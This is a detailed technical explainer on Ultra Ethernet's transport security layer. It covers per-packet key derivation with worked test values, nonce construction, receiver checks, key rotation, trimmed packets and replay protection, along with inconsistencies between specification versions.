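The default derivation uses AES-CMAC-256, a function built from the AES cipher. It takes a 256-bit key and a message and returns 128 bits that look random to anyone without the key. The adapter needs 352 bits, 256 for the packet key and 96 for the nonce mask, so it calls the function three times with the same key, changing only a counter at the start of the message. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this construction a key derivation function in counter mode.

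If the packet uses IPv4 or carries an SSI, the message is 16 bytes long:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Label | 2 | "U1" or "U2" in ASCII, the standard code for text |
| Separator | 1 | Zero |
| Context | 10 | Epoch (2 bytes), rekey value (4), SSI or IPv4 address (4) |
| Length | 2 | 352, the number of output bits |

In cluster mode, the adapter carries out these steps:

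1. It looks up the domain key by the SDI and association number.
2. It joins the epoch, rekey value and source to form the context.
3. It adds the label, separator and length.
4. It puts the counter value 1 in front and calls AES-CMAC-256 with the domain key.
5. It repeats the call with the counter values 2 and 3.
6. It joins the first and second outputs to form the packet key.
7. It takes the first 96 bits of the third output as the nonce mask and discards the remaining 32.

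The message fits exactly into one AES block, so the three calls take three block encryptions, plus some preparation the adapter can do once per domain key. Encrypting 4,096 bytes takes 256 block encryptions, so deriving a new key for every packet would add a little over one percent to the AES work, plus the setup of the new key. The share is larger for short packets such as acknowledgements, and the receiver can't start decrypting until it has derived the key.

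An adapter could avoid some of this work by caching recently derived keys. A key and its mask occupy 44 bytes, so a cache for all 9,999 other members of a 10,000-endpoint domain would need about 440 kilobytes, less than the 5.1 megabytes that IPsec would need. The adapter can also discard any entry and recompute it later.

IPv6 packets without an SSI need a longer message because the address takes 16 bytes. The context consists of four zero bytes, the epoch, the rekey value and the address, for a total of 26 bytes. The whole message is 32 bytes, exactly two AES blocks, and the derivation takes about twice as much computation.

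The derivation does not strengthen a weak domain key. An attacker who captures a packet can see everything that goes into the context. If the domain key came from a password, the attacker could try likely passwords, derive the packet key from each one and check whether the packet's tag matches. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium therefore requires a secret 256-bit domain key chosen so that every value is equally likely.

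The readable context can also help an attacker with physical access to an adapter. Chips use slightly different amounts of power depending on the data they process, and an attacker who knows the inputs can sometimes recover a key by measuring these differences over many operations. The adapter repeatedly derives keys from the same domain key, which makes such measurements easier. The consortium encourages vendors to build in protection against this attack and have an outside laboratory test the derivation.

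Vendors can use other functions instead of AES-CMAC-256, but the specification doesn't define them. All endpoints in a domain would have to support the same alternative, so an operator with adapters from several vendors should use the default.

### A worked example

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium publishes test values for the derivation. In its IPv4 example for cluster mode, a packet arrives from 192.168.42.1. The values below are in hexadecimal, with two digits for each byte. The domain key is

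`34448a06 4292601b 11a0978f 56a2d34c f3fc35ed e1a6bc04 f8db3e52 43a2b0ca`

The packet also contains a 64-bit field, which the specification calls the time-stamp counter:

`1dc0 74e500000023`

The first two bytes are the epoch, 1dc0, and the other six are the sender's packet counter. Under the domain's settings in this example, the rekey value is the counter's top 16 bits, 74e5. The sender would keep this value for 2^32 packets, about 4.3 billion, before its packet key changed.

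The context has three parts:

| Part | Value | Bytes in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 1dc0 | `1d c0` |
| Rekey value | 74e5, extended to four bytes | `00 00 74 e5` |
| Source address | 192.168.42.1 | `c0 a8 2a 01` |

The last row is the ordinary IPv4 address in hexadecimal: 192 is c0, 168 is a8, 42 is 2a and 1 is 01. Joined together, the ten bytes are

`1d c0 00 00 74 e5 c0 a8 2a 01`

The adapter puts the label and separator in front of the context and the length after it. The letter U has the ASCII code 55 and the digit 1 has the code 31, so the label is `55 31`. The length, 352, is `01 60`. This gives 15 bytes that stay the same in all three calls:

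`55 31 00 1d c0 00 00 74 e5 c0 a8 2a 01 01 60`

Adding the counter completes the 16-byte message. The first call, for example, uses

`01 55 31 00 1d c0 00 00 74 e5 c0 a8 2a 01 01 60`

and the other two begin with `02` and `03`. The outputs are:

| Call | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `151b4ddb 30112971 ddeff321 3000ee74` | First half of the packet key |
| 2 | `d8f18aac 2135601f 1e5215e5 05fed449` | Second half of the packet key |
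| 3 | `a7c6992c 26b0bd5d d5c20e0c`, followed by 32 unused bits | Nonce mask |

The packet key is `151b4ddb…3000ee74` followed by `d8f18aac…05fed449`. If the next packet comes from 192.168.42.2, only the last byte of the context changes, but all three outputs are completely different.

### The order of the two halves

An engineer who followed the formula in version 1.0.1 literally would get a different key. That formula puts the output of call 2 before the output of call 1:

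packet key = output 2 || output 1

This contradicts the published example, in which the key begins with the output of call 1. It also differs from NIST's counter mode, which joins the outputs in call order. The discrepancy was probably only notational. Version 1.0.1 also writes the mask, which comes from call 3, to the left of the key, so it seems to list all the outputs from last to first.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium changed the formula in version 1.0.2 to match its reference code and byte order. It also clarified which 96 bits of the third output form the mask, a point that version 1.0.1 had left to the examples. The release notes for 1.0.3 list no further change to the derivation. Adapter builders should still work from the latest version, as the Consortium recommends on its page of older releases.

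The consortium treats the new key formula as a correction, which adapters must adopt to conform to the specification. An adapter that joins the halves in the wrong order still produces valid-looking keys and works with other adapters that make the same mistake. When it exchanges packets with a correct adapter, every integrity check fails. A vendor that tests its products only against each other wouldn't notice the error.

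Direct mode does not use the derivation, so the error doesn't affect it. If two adapters can communicate in direct mode but not in cluster mode, an administrator should suspect the derivation. The test program in the consortium's reference code, `test_uec_kdf.c`, generates the published examples, and the consortium checked them against NIST's test values. Vendors can run the same inputs through their hardware and compare the results. If the key is wrong, the likely cause is the order of the halves or a mistake in the message. If the key is correct but the mask is wrong, the likely cause is the choice of bits from the third output.

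### Who can compute which key

Cluster mode gives every sender its own packet key, but each member of the domain can compute all of them:

| Packet key | Endpoints that can obtain it | What a valid tag tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mode, any sender | All members | Some member sent the packet |
| Cluster mode, endpoint 1's key | All members | Some member sent the packet |
| Client-server mode, client A to server | Client A and the server | Client A sent the packet |
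| Client-server mode, server to client A | Client A and the server | The server sent the packet |

This table leaves out the domain manager, which distributes the domain keys and so could compute every packet key in direct and cluster mode. In client-server mode, it could do the same if it holds the server's key.

Although Hoefler and colleagues call cluster mode's packet key a source key, cluster mode doesn't authenticate senders to fellow members any better than direct mode does. Deriving the key requires no secret that belongs to the sender alone. An attacker who has obtained job A's domain key from endpoint 3 can therefore impersonate endpoint 1 by using endpoint 1's SSI in both the packet and the derivation.

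In both modes, the only protection against impersonation inside a domain is that the adapters keep the domain key from ordinary programs. Members that don't trust each other's adapters need separate domains, or keys that only two endpoints share.

In client-server mode, no other client can compute client A's key, so a valid tag identifies client A's endpoint to the server. The tag doesn't identify the process or job on that endpoint, so the server still relies on the JobID for that.

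### How a client holds keys for both directions

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium describes client-server mode in two places that do not quite agree. A table of the exchanges between two clients and a server shows a single key for each client. The server derives this key to decrypt the client's packets and again to encrypt its replies, and the client uses it in direct mode for both. But the formulas have different labels for the two directions. For a client at 192.168.42.1 in epoch 1dc0, the 15 fixed bytes would be

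client to server: `55 31 00 1d c0 00 00 00 00 c0 a8 2a 01 01 60`

server to client: `55 32 00 1d c0 00 00 00 00 c0 a8 2a 01 01 60`

The two lines differ only in the second byte but produce unrelated keys. The consortium publishes the result for the second line, a packet key that begins with `245e67ab`. Its example labels the address as the source, although the formula calls for the destination. A server that follows the formulas therefore has two keys for each client, and the client needs both keys and a nonce mask for each.

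The specification's key database has no obvious place for them. Endpoints need a domain's second key slot for key changes, and there is only one field for a nonce mask. A vendor could add separate sending and receiving entries for clients. The release notes for versions 1.0.2 and 1.0.3 do not mention the discrepancy.

With a separate key for each direction, the tag is wrong if an attacker sends an endpoint's own packet back to it. If both directions used the same key, only the other checks on the packet would prevent the endpoint from accepting it. The IETF draft by Xia and colleagues therefore requires the key derivation to include a direction marker when endpoints use a root key in both directions. Ultra Ethernet's labels have this effect in client-server mode.

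A single key would not by itself repeat a nonce, since the nonce contains the sender's SSI or IPv4 address. Incompatibility between products is the more likely problem. If one vendor's client expects a single key and another vendor's server derives two, packets will fail the integrity check in at least one direction. Operators who plan to use client-server mode with mixed adapters should ask the vendors how many keys a client stores and test traffic both ways. With two keys per client, the example cluster would have 26 client keys instead of 13, and 40 keys in total instead of 27.

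Because the epoch is an input to these formulas, the server's derived keys change whenever the domain manager advances it. A cluster-mode member can compute the new keys itself, but a direct-mode client has to receive them, so a new epoch for a storage server with thousands of clients would require thousands of deliveries. The specification allows a separate epoch for each source, which could limit the change to one client.

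The specification describes how a server can derive a client's key from an IPv6 address, but the client uses direct mode, which requires an SSI on IPv6 networks. An operator who sets up a client-server domain on an IPv6 network should therefore give every member an SSI, which adds four bytes to each packet.

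## Encrypting, sending and checking a packet

Once endpoint 1 has the packet key and the nonce mask, it writes a security header, builds the nonce, encrypts the contents and adds the integrity tag. Endpoint 2 must then check the result before accessing memory. Suppose the packet from the worked example above, sent from 192.168.42.1 in a cluster-mode domain, carries 4,096 bytes of job A's training data (SDI 101) over IPv4 and UDP.

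### The security header

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines these fields for the TSS header:

| Field | Bits | Purpose | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 5 | Marks the header as a TSS header | The code for TSS |
| SSI present | 1 | Shows whether the header contains an SSI | 0 |
| Reserved | 1 | None | – |
| Association number | 1 | Selects one of two domain keys | 0 |
| SDI | 24 | Names the secure domain | 101 |
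| SSI (optional) | 32 | Names the sender | Absent |
| Time-stamp counter | 64 | Holds the epoch (16 bits) and the packet counter (48 bits) | `1dc0 74e500000023` |

The header takes 12 bytes without an SSI and 16 bytes with one. The time-stamp counter contains no time, despite its name. The sender adds one to the packet counter for every packet, including resent ones. A resent packet therefore keeps its old sequence number but gets a new counter value, and so a new nonce.

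Endpoint 1 leaves all these fields unencrypted because endpoint 2 needs them to find the domain key and work out the packet key and nonce. An attacker can read the fields but can't usefully change them, because the integrity tag covers them.

### Two ways to carry the packet

Over UDP, the TSS header comes directly after the UDP header, whose destination port is 4793. The source port holds an entropy value, which switches use to choose a path. The sender varies this value to spread packets over different paths.

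UET can also run directly over IP, an option the consortium describes as experimental. UET has no IP protocol number of its own, so operators can configure one of the numbers the IETF sets aside for experiments and testing. A four-byte entropy header comes before the TSS header, which saves four bytes compared with using UDP. All members of a secure domain must use the same format.

The entropy value stays readable in both formats, so switches can spread encrypted packets without holding keys. Rambus points out that only the network adapters need TSS, not the switches.

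### Setting what stays readable

Two offsets in the domain's settings divide the packet. Both are measured from the start of the packet's UET part, which in this example is the first byte after the UDP header.

- The authentication offset (Aoff) counts backwards, towards the IP header, and sets where authentication begins.
- The cipher offset (Coff) counts forwards and sets where encryption begins.

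The tag covers everything from the first boundary to the end of the data. Between the two boundaries, the contents are authenticated but readable.

In the example, an Aoff of 16 bytes extends back over the 8-byte UDP header and the two IPv4 addresses. A Coff of 12 bytes covers only the TSS header. The adapter stores both offsets in units of two bytes, so the settings are 8 and 6.

| Part of the packet | Bytes | Authenticated | Encrypted |
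|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 header before the addresses | 12 | No | No |
| Source and destination addresses | 8 | Yes | No |
| UDP header | 8 | Yes, with the checksum set to zero | No |
| TSS header | 12 | Yes | No |
| Packet delivery header | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Semantics header | 44 | Yes | Yes |
| Data | 4,096 | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity tag | 16 | – | – |

An Aoff only four bytes longer would include the IPv4 time-to-live field in the authenticated part. Every router reduces that field by one, so the tag would no longer match and the connection would break across routers. An Aoff that is too short can leave out the source address, which the consortium forbids if the key derivation uses the address, as it does here.

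A Coff of 12 bytes is the most protective setting, and the consortium recommends it. An observer sees the addresses, ports and TSS header, but not the JobID, the memory key or the sequence number. The operator can move the boundary further into the packet to make it easier to inspect and debug:

| Where encryption begins | Coff in the example | What else an observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| After the TSS header | 12 bytes | Nothing |
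| After the packet delivery header | 28 bytes | Sequence numbers and connection identifiers |
| After the semantics header | 72 bytes | Also the JobID, memory key and target address |

The middle setting is often enough to investigate lost packets, and it keeps the memory keys hidden. Since there is only one boundary, the operator can't expose the semantics header while hiding the delivery header in front of it.

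Even with the last setting, an attacker can't change the readable headers without invalidating the tag. The attacker can still learn which job is running, how it lays out its memory and when each buffer is in use. They could also use copied memory keys if they later obtained the domain key, or if the program exposed the same memory through an unprotected service.

Moving the boundary where encryption begins is risky when headers differ in length. UET has a 44-byte semantics header and shorter ones of 20 and 32 bytes for some short messages. If encryption always began after 72 bytes, a packet with a 20-byte semantics header would expose its first 24 bytes of data. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires TSS to encrypt all the data, so the adapter would have to adjust the boundary for each packet, and the receiver would have to use the same boundary. The delivery sublayer may supply the offset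 with each packet, but the most protective setting avoids the problem.

### Building the nonce

The last 64 bits of the 96-bit nonce are always the time-stamp counter, and the start depends on how the domain identifies senders:

| Type of packet | Start of the nonce |
|---|---|
| IPv4 or IPv6 with an SSI | SSI (32 bits) |
| IPv4 without an SSI | Source address (32 bits) |
| IPv6 without an SSI | SDI (24 bits) |

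The example uses IPv4 without an SSI, so endpoint 1 joins its address, c0a82a01 in hexadecimal, to the time-stamp counter. It then combines the result with the nonce mask by exclusive or:

| Value | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| Nonce | `c0a82a01 1dc074e5 00000023` |
| Mask | `a7c6992c 26b0bd5d d5c20e0c` |
| Input to the cipher | `676eb32d 3b70c9b8 d5c20e2f` |

For the next packet, the counter ends in 24 instead of 23, and the input to the cipher ends in 28 instead of 2f. Endpoint 2 computes the same values from the headers and its copy of the domain key, so endpoint 1 does not have to send the nonce separately.

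Hoefler and colleagues explain that the secret mask protects against attacks that rely on a fixed nonce. If many senders encrypt the same predictable data with the same nonce but different keys, an attacker can test each guessed key against all their packets at once.

Nonce uniqueness depends on the source identifier and the counter, because applying the same mask to two nonces doesn't change whether they are equal.

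### Why direct mode over IPv6 needs an SSI

An IPv6 address is too long to fit in the nonce. Without an SSI, the nonce starts with the SDI instead, which is the same for every member of the domain.

Suppose job A uses direct mode over IPv6, and endpoints 1 and 2 each send their first packet in epoch 0. Both packet counters start at zero:

| | Endpoint 1 | Endpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Job A's domain key | Job A's domain key |
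| Nonce without an SSI | `00000065 00000000 00000000` | `00000065 00000000 00000000` |
| Nonce with SSIs 1 and 2 | `00000001 00000000 00000000` | `00000002 00000000 00000000` |

The hexadecimal number 65 is the SDI, 101. Without SSIs, the two endpoints encrypt different data with the same key and nonce, and use the same mask. An eavesdropper could combine the packets to cancel out the keystream and use the tags to prepare forgeries. The endpoints' second packets would also share a nonce, as would every later pair. If all six of job A's endpoints were sending, each nonce could occur six times.

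The Ultra Ethernet Consortium therefore requires an SSI in every IPv6 packet in direct mode. Cluster mode does not need one because it derives each packet key from the sender's full IPv6 address, so endpoints that use the same nonce have different keys.

In cluster mode over IPv6 without SSIs, the 24-bit SDI and 64-bit counter make up only 88 bits of the nonce, and the consortium's nonce table does not define the other eight. The values above use eight zeros at the front. Neither the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) nor its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list a change to this table. If two vendors set these bits differently, every integrity check between their adapters fails. Vendors can compare their results with the consortium's reference code for packet encryption, or operators can avoid the problem by using SSIs.

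### What the sender does

For each protected packet, endpoint 1 carries out these steps:

1. The packet delivery sublayer passes the packet to TSS with the SDI of its secure domain.
2. TSS looks up the domain's settings and obtains the packet key.
3. It adds the TSS header with the current epoch and the next counter value.
4. It builds the nonce and applies the mask.
5. It encrypts everything after the Coff boundary, computes the tag and appends it.

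If any step fails, for example because the domain's settings are invalid, the adapter must drop the packet and never send it unencrypted. It also drops the packet if the counter has passed the limit for the current key.

Packets from unprotected services skip these steps and leave the adapter unchanged. The adapter counts protected and unprotected packets separately.

### What the receiver checks

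Endpoint 2 first uses Ethernet's checksum to discard frames damaged on the last link. TSS then makes the following checks in order. In the counter names, XX stands for the SDI and PP for the adapter's port.

| Check | If the packet fails | Counter that increases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The packet has a TSS header | Pass it on, marked as unauthenticated | `inPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` |
| 2. The adapter has an entry for the SDI | Drop it | `ifPPInErroredPkts` |
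| 3. The association number selects an enabled key | Drop it | `sdiXXInInvalidSa` |
| 4. The packet format, offsets, SSI setting and key are valid for the domain | Drop it | `sdiXXInInvalid` |
| 5. The epoch is recent enough, if the operator has enabled this check | Drop it | `sdiXXInLatePkts` |
| 6. The integrity tag is correct | Drop it | `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` |

The adapter obtains the packet key after check 4 and builds the nonce after check 5. If the tag is correct, the adapter increases `sdiXXInAuthPkts`, marks the decrypted packet as authenticated, and passes it to the delivery sublayer. The delivery sublayer checks the sequence number, and the semantics sublayer checks the JobID and the binding to the secure domain before the packet can reach a buffer.

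An unencrypted packet passes check 1, so the later binding check must stop it from reaching protected services. If an adapter's maker leaves out the binding check, an attacker could bypass the encryption by sending unencrypted UET packets.

Check 3 depends on a two-bit setting. In version 1.0.1 of the specification, 01 accepts only packets that use key 1, 10 accepts only those that use key 0, and 11 accepts both. A programmer might expect 01 to enable key 0 instead. An adapter with the bits reversed would work normally while both keys were enabled, but would drop every packet whenever only one was.

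When failures at check 6 exceed a threshold the operator sets, endpoint 2 must notify the domain manager and drop all packets in the domain. This limits forgery attempts, but it also lets an attacker disrupt the job. Anyone who can inject packets can copy the SDI from genuine traffic and send packets with false tags until endpoint 2 stops accepting job A's real packets.

A high threshold makes this disruption harder and reduces security only slightly. For a packet of the size in the example, a forged tag has roughly a 1 in 2^120 chance of being correct. Even after a million attempts, the chance of success is only about 1 in 2^100, as long as no sender has repeated a nonce.

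### How much space the protection takes

The header and the 16-byte tag add 28 bytes to each packet without an SSI and 32 bytes with one:

| Data in the packet | Added without an SSI | Added with an SSI |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 0.7 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 256 bytes | 10.9 percent | 12.5 percent |

These percentages compare the added bytes with the data alone. A packet also has Ethernet, IP, UDP and UET headers, which take about 106 bytes in the example, including Ethernet's checksum. TSS makes a whole packet with 256 bytes of data about 8 to 9 percent larger. If the network would otherwise use UET's own four-byte checksum, the net increase is four bytes smaller, because the TSS tag replaces that checksum.

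The extra bytes are therefore almost negligible for large training transfers. A job that sends many small messages loses noticeably more bandwidth to them, and acknowledgements carry the same 28 or 32 bytes but no bulk data.

The protected packet must also fit within the network's maximum packet size. The example packet is 4,212 bytes from the start of its IP header, compared with 4,184 without TSS. An operator who has set the switches' limit to exactly 4,184 bytes must raise it before turning on TSS.

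### Packets that a switch has trimmed

A switch with a full buffer usually drops new packets, and the sender may need some time to discover the loss. With packet trimming, an optional feature of Ultra Ethernet, the switch forwards the beginning of the packet instead:

1. It cuts off the end of the packet, including the tag and usually all the data.
2. It corrects the IP header and marks the packet as trimmed.
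3. It normally places the packet in a separate queue, where it can overtake full packets.
4. Endpoint 2 identifies the missing packet from the remaining headers and asks endpoint 1 to resend it.

About 60 trimmed packets take up as much space as one packet with 4 kilobytes of data. The switch doesn't need a key to trim a packet, even an encrypted one.

Endpoint 2 can still decrypt the part of the packet that remains. AES-GCM combines the data with a keystream, so decrypting the first bytes doesn't require the later ones. But without the tag and the rest of the packet, the endpoint can't tell whether an attacker has changed the bytes it received. An attacker could, for example, flip bits in the encrypted sequence number and observe which packet endpoint 2 then reports as missing.

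The Ultra Ethernet Consortium accepts this risk but limits what a trimmed packet can do. Endpoint 2 can drop the packet or pass it on marked as unauthenticated. The delivery sublayer may use it to adjust the sending rate or request a retransmission, but must not use it to open a connection or write data to memory. A false trimmed packet can therefore slow a job or cause unnecessary retransmissions. Switches' congestion marks carry a similar risk because the tag does not cover them either.

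Trimmed packets do not count as authentication failures. If they did, ordinary congestion could push a domain over its failure threshold and stop the job. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium also clarified in version 1.0.3 that an endpoint does not request a retransmission when it receives a trimmed acknowledgement.

Operators who turn on TSS have to check how much of each packet their switches keep when trimming. Without encryption, UET over UDP needs at least 24 bytes after the IP header, with 8 for UDP and 16 for the packet delivery header. The consortium allows another 16 bytes for the TSS header, which raises the minimum to 40. If a switch still kept only 24 bytes of a packet with an SSI, the UDP and TSS headers would fill them, and the packet delivery header would be lost. Endpoint 2 could detect that the switch had trimmed a packet from endpoint 1, but could not identify which one to request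 again.

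## Rotating keys and rejecting replayed packets

An endpoint that sends at full speed can use up a key's safe lifetime in seconds or minutes, so the domain manager has to replace keys while a job is running. Endpoints also have to recognize replayed packets, which still have valid integrity tags.

### How many packets one key can encrypt

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium puts the limit for one key between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets (about 134 million to 24.3 billion). On an 800-gigabit link, with 4,096 bytes of data per packet, an endpoint can send about 24 million packets a second. At that rate, it reaches the lower limit in about 6 seconds and the upper limit in about 17 minutes.

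There is a limit because AES's keystream is not perfectly random. AES turns each 16-byte input into a 16-byte output, and under one key two different inputs never give the same output. A truly random keystream would sometimes repeat a block by chance. After q blocks, the probability of at least one repeat is roughly

q² / 2^129

An attacker who already knows much of the data can use the absence of repeats to rule out some guesses about the rest. A packet with 4,096 bytes of data takes about 2^8 blocks, so 2^27 packets take about 2^35 blocks, and by the formula the attacker's advantage is at most about 2^-59. For 2^34.5 packets, it is at most about 2^-44, or 1 in 18 trillion. Going slightly over the limit is therefore far less serious than repeating a nonce, but the risk grows with the square of the traffic.

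The consortium gives a range because the limit depends on the security model. In the single-user model, the attacker tries to break one particular key, while in the multi-user model, the attacker targets many keys and needs to break only one. The consortium does not say which limit belongs to which model or what chance of a successful attack it considers acceptable. Large clusters use many keys, so a cautious operator would plan for the lower limit.

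Each sender tracks its key use with its packet counter, and the operator sets two thresholds. At the first, the endpoint should warn the domain manager. At the second, it must drop all further packets in the domain until it has a new key. If the operator chooses the upper limit and the manager needs up to a minute to deliver a key to every member, the warning should come at 22.8 billion packets or earlier, because a sender can transmit about 1.5 billion packets in that minute. With the lower limit, a sender could reach the limit long before this manager delivered the new key.

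### When 1,000 endpoints share a direct-mode key

In direct mode, all members encrypt with the domain key itself, but each one counts only its own packets. If 1,000 endpoints each stop at the limit for one key, together they use the key about 1,000 times as much as intended. By the formula above, the attacker's advantage becomes about a million times larger:

| Each sender stops after | One sender | 1,000 senders with one key |
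|---|---|---|
| 2^27 packets | 2^-59 | 2^-39, about 1 in 550 billion |
| 2^34.5 packets | 2^-44 | 2^-24, about 1 in 17 million |

To keep the key's total use within the limit, the operator has to divide the limit among the senders. Under the upper limit, each of the 1,000 endpoints could send 24.3 million packets, which takes one second at full speed. Under the lower limit, each could send 134,000, which takes less than 6 milliseconds. No domain manager could replace keys on 1,000 endpoints that often. Even if the job used only 10 percent of its links' capacity, the manager would have at most ten seconds between replacements.

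Direct mode is more practical for a small domain. With six endpoints, as in job A of the example cluster, each could send at full speed for nearly three minutes under the upper limit. The manager could also add up the packet totals that endpoints have to report, instead of giving each sender an equal share.

The packet counter can also cause the manager to underestimate how much a key has been used, because it resets to zero whenever the epoch changes. In direct mode, a new epoch does not change the encryption key, so an adapter that relies only on this counter would restart its count for a key it has already used heavily. The manager should therefore keep a running total for each direct-mode key across epochs.

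### Changing the domain key

The domain manager can rotate the key at any time, using each endpoint's two key slots and the association number that selects between them. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines this procedure:

1. The manager tells all members to move to the other association number. It supplies the new key or explains how to obtain it, and sets the epoch to zero.
2. Each endpoint puts the new key in the free slot, selects it for sending and accepts packets under both keys.
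3. All endpoints send with the new key. Each one resets its packet counter to zero for its first packet under that key.
4. After a transition period, each endpoint stops accepting the old key and clears its count of failed integrity checks.

The second step is risky if the endpoints carry it out at different times. If endpoint 1 selects the new key for sending before endpoint 2 has installed it, endpoint 2 drops endpoint 1's packets. The manager can avoid this by splitting the step in two, so that no endpoint sends with the new key until every endpoint can receive with it:

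| Stage | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Sends with | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | Old key | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Every endpoint installs the new key | Old key | New key | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Every endpoint switches | Old key | New key | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Every endpoint retires the old key | Disabled | New key | 1 | 1 |

The next rotation uses slot 0 again. The transition has to last long enough for the slowest endpoint to switch and for packets already in the network to arrive. It must also be shorter than the key's lifetime.

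Key rotation is harder in direct mode because the key database in version 1.0.1 has only one field for the nonce mask. If the manager changed the mask along with the key, an endpoint could not decrypt packets under both keys during the transition. The manager could keep the same mask, or the adapter could store a separate mask for each key. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium clarified the mask in version 1.0.3, including in the section on key rotation, so adapter makers should check the newer text.

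### What a failed rotation looks like

Suppose endpoint 2 makes a mistake while the rest of job A's domain rotates correctly. The counters point to the cause:

| Mistake | Counter that rises |
|---|---|
| Endpoint 2 misses the rotation and knows only the old key | `sdiXXInInvalidSa` on endpoint 2, and later on the other endpoints |
| Endpoint 2 installs the wrong key | `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` on endpoint 2 and on the endpoints to which it sends |
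| Endpoint 2 installs the right key but keeps the old epoch, and rejects old epochs | `sdiXXInLatePkts` on endpoint 2 |

In the first case, endpoint 2 drops the others' packets as soon as they switch. The others still accept its packets until they retire the old key, so for a while traffic passes only from endpoint 2 to the others. If endpoint 2 misses two rotations in a row, the packets it receives carry an association number that it accepts, but its key in that slot is outdated, so it reports failed integrity checks instead.

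If the new key reaches every endpoint too late, `sdiXXOutInvokeFail` rises on the senders that have reached their limit.

The application sees none of these causes, only messages that never complete. By default, an adapter resends a packet up to five times before it reports a failure. In the consortium's example design, the waiting time doubles with each attempt, so a first timeout of 1 millisecond gives

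1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 milliseconds

before the adapter closes the connection. A manager that leaves endpoints without a common key for longer than this can interrupt a training run, even if every endpoint receives the right key in the end.

A wrong key on endpoint 2 can also make other endpoints exceed their threshold for failed integrity checks, which stops all their traffic in the domain. A completed rotation clears the count, so the manager can restore traffic by rotating again with the correct key.

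### Automatic rekeying in cluster mode

As described above, a sender in cluster mode can change its packet key automatically, using bits from its packet counter. The adapter selects these bits with a mask and a shift:

rekey value = (packet counter AND mask) >> shift

The operation >> moves the selected bits to the right. In the worked example above, the shift is 32 and the packet key changes after 2^32 packets, or about three minutes at full speed. This interval is safely below the upper limit but 32 times the lower one. To stay within the lower limit, an operator can use a shift of 27 and the mask `FFFFF8000000`, so that the key changes every 2^27 packets.

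Receivers need no message or transition period when the key changes, because each packet carries the counter value from which the receiver derives that packet's key. Packets from before and after the change can therefore arrive in any order. All members of the domain must use the same mask and shift.

The specification's description of the key database allows shifts from 0 to 31, but its example uses 32. Neither the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.2 Release Notes* (2026) nor the notes for version 1.0.3 correct this inconsistency. An adapter that stored the shift in five bits would store 32 as 0. It would still derive the right keys for a sender's first 2^32 packets, because the rekey value is initially zero with either shift. After that, every integrity check between this adapter and a correct one would fail, so a short compatibility test would miss the problem.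 Using a shift of 27 avoids it.

Operators also need to raise the threshold at which senders stop, because automatic rekeying does not reset the packet counter that the endpoint compares with it. If the threshold stayed at 2^34.5, the endpoint would stop sending after 17 minutes even though each packet key had encrypted only 2^27 packets. With a higher threshold, the 48-bit counter lasts for more than four months at full speed. The manager then has to rotate the domain key mainly for other reasons, such as removing a member.

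Client-server mode has no automatic rekeying. A busy client or server therefore reaches the limit for its packet key much sooner, and the manager has to provide a new key or epoch.

### Epochs and restarted endpoints

The domain manager can increase the epoch without replacing the domain key:

| | New epoch | New domain key |
|---|---|---|
| Domain key | Stays the same | Changes |
| Packet key | Changes only if endpoints derive it | Changes |
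| Epoch | Increases | Returns to zero |
| Packet counter | Returns to zero | Returns to zero |

The nonce includes the epoch, so the counter can return to zero in a new epoch without repeating a nonce. The epoch must never go backwards under the same domain key, so the manager has to rotate the key before the epoch's 65,536 possible values run out.

This matters most when an endpoint restarts. If endpoint 3 has lost its counter, it must contact the domain manager before sending. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires the manager to respond by advancing the epoch or rotating the key. The manager can advance the epoch for the whole domain or only for endpoint 3.

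An endpoint can resume without a new epoch if it has saved its counter in storage that survives a power failure. An adapter could not save the counter for every packet at 24 million packets a second, but it could save a value one billion ahead of the current one and resume from that value after a restart. It would then need to write to storage only about every 40 seconds, and a restart would skip at most a billion values, a small fraction of a 48-bit counter's range.

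### Removing an endpoint

The domain manager can remove an endpoint by rotating the key and leaving that endpoint out, or by creating a new domain for the remaining members.

To exclude a removed endpoint, the manager must replace the domain key, not just advance the epoch. In cluster mode, an endpoint that still has the old domain key can derive the packet keys for any epoch, because it can read the epoch in each packet. In direct mode, advancing the epoch doesn't change the packet key. The manager must also avoid deriving the new domain key from the old one and public values, since the removed endpoint could do the same calculation.

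A removed endpoint can still send valid packets until the others retire the old key. After an ordinary departure, a normal transition period does little harm. If an attacker may control the endpoint, the manager can shorten the transition or end it immediately. Receivers would then reject old-key packets already in the network, but the senders would re-encrypt them with the new key and resend them.

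Creating a new domain takes more work. The manager needs a free SDI and has to bind the job's services to it. The endpoints also need new connections, because UET does not allow packets from different secure domains on the same connection. However, the manager can test the new domain before moving the job.

Neither method protects traffic sent before the removal. If the removed endpoint recorded encrypted packets and kept the old key, it can still decrypt them. A new member that receives the current key can also decrypt earlier traffic under that key. An operator can prevent this by also rotating the key when an endpoint joins.

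### Replayed packets and new connections

TSS does not track which packet counters it has received, so a replayed packet passes the integrity check for as long as the receiver accepts the key. Automatic rekeying doesn't prevent this because the receiver derives the old packet key again from the replayed packet's header. The packet delivery sublayer has to detect the duplicate.

Replayed packets are straightforward to reject on an open connection because the receiver tracks the 32-bit sequence numbers it has received and does not deliver the same one twice. A genuine retransmission carries a flag. If a duplicate arrives without this flag, the receiver drops it and counts the event, which can alert the operator to an attack.

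Replayed packets are harder to reject once the connection has closed, because the receiver deletes its record of sequence numbers. UET normally lets the first packet open a connection and write data immediately. An attacker could record an opening packet, wait for the connection to close and send the packet again. The receiver would open a new connection and repeat the write.

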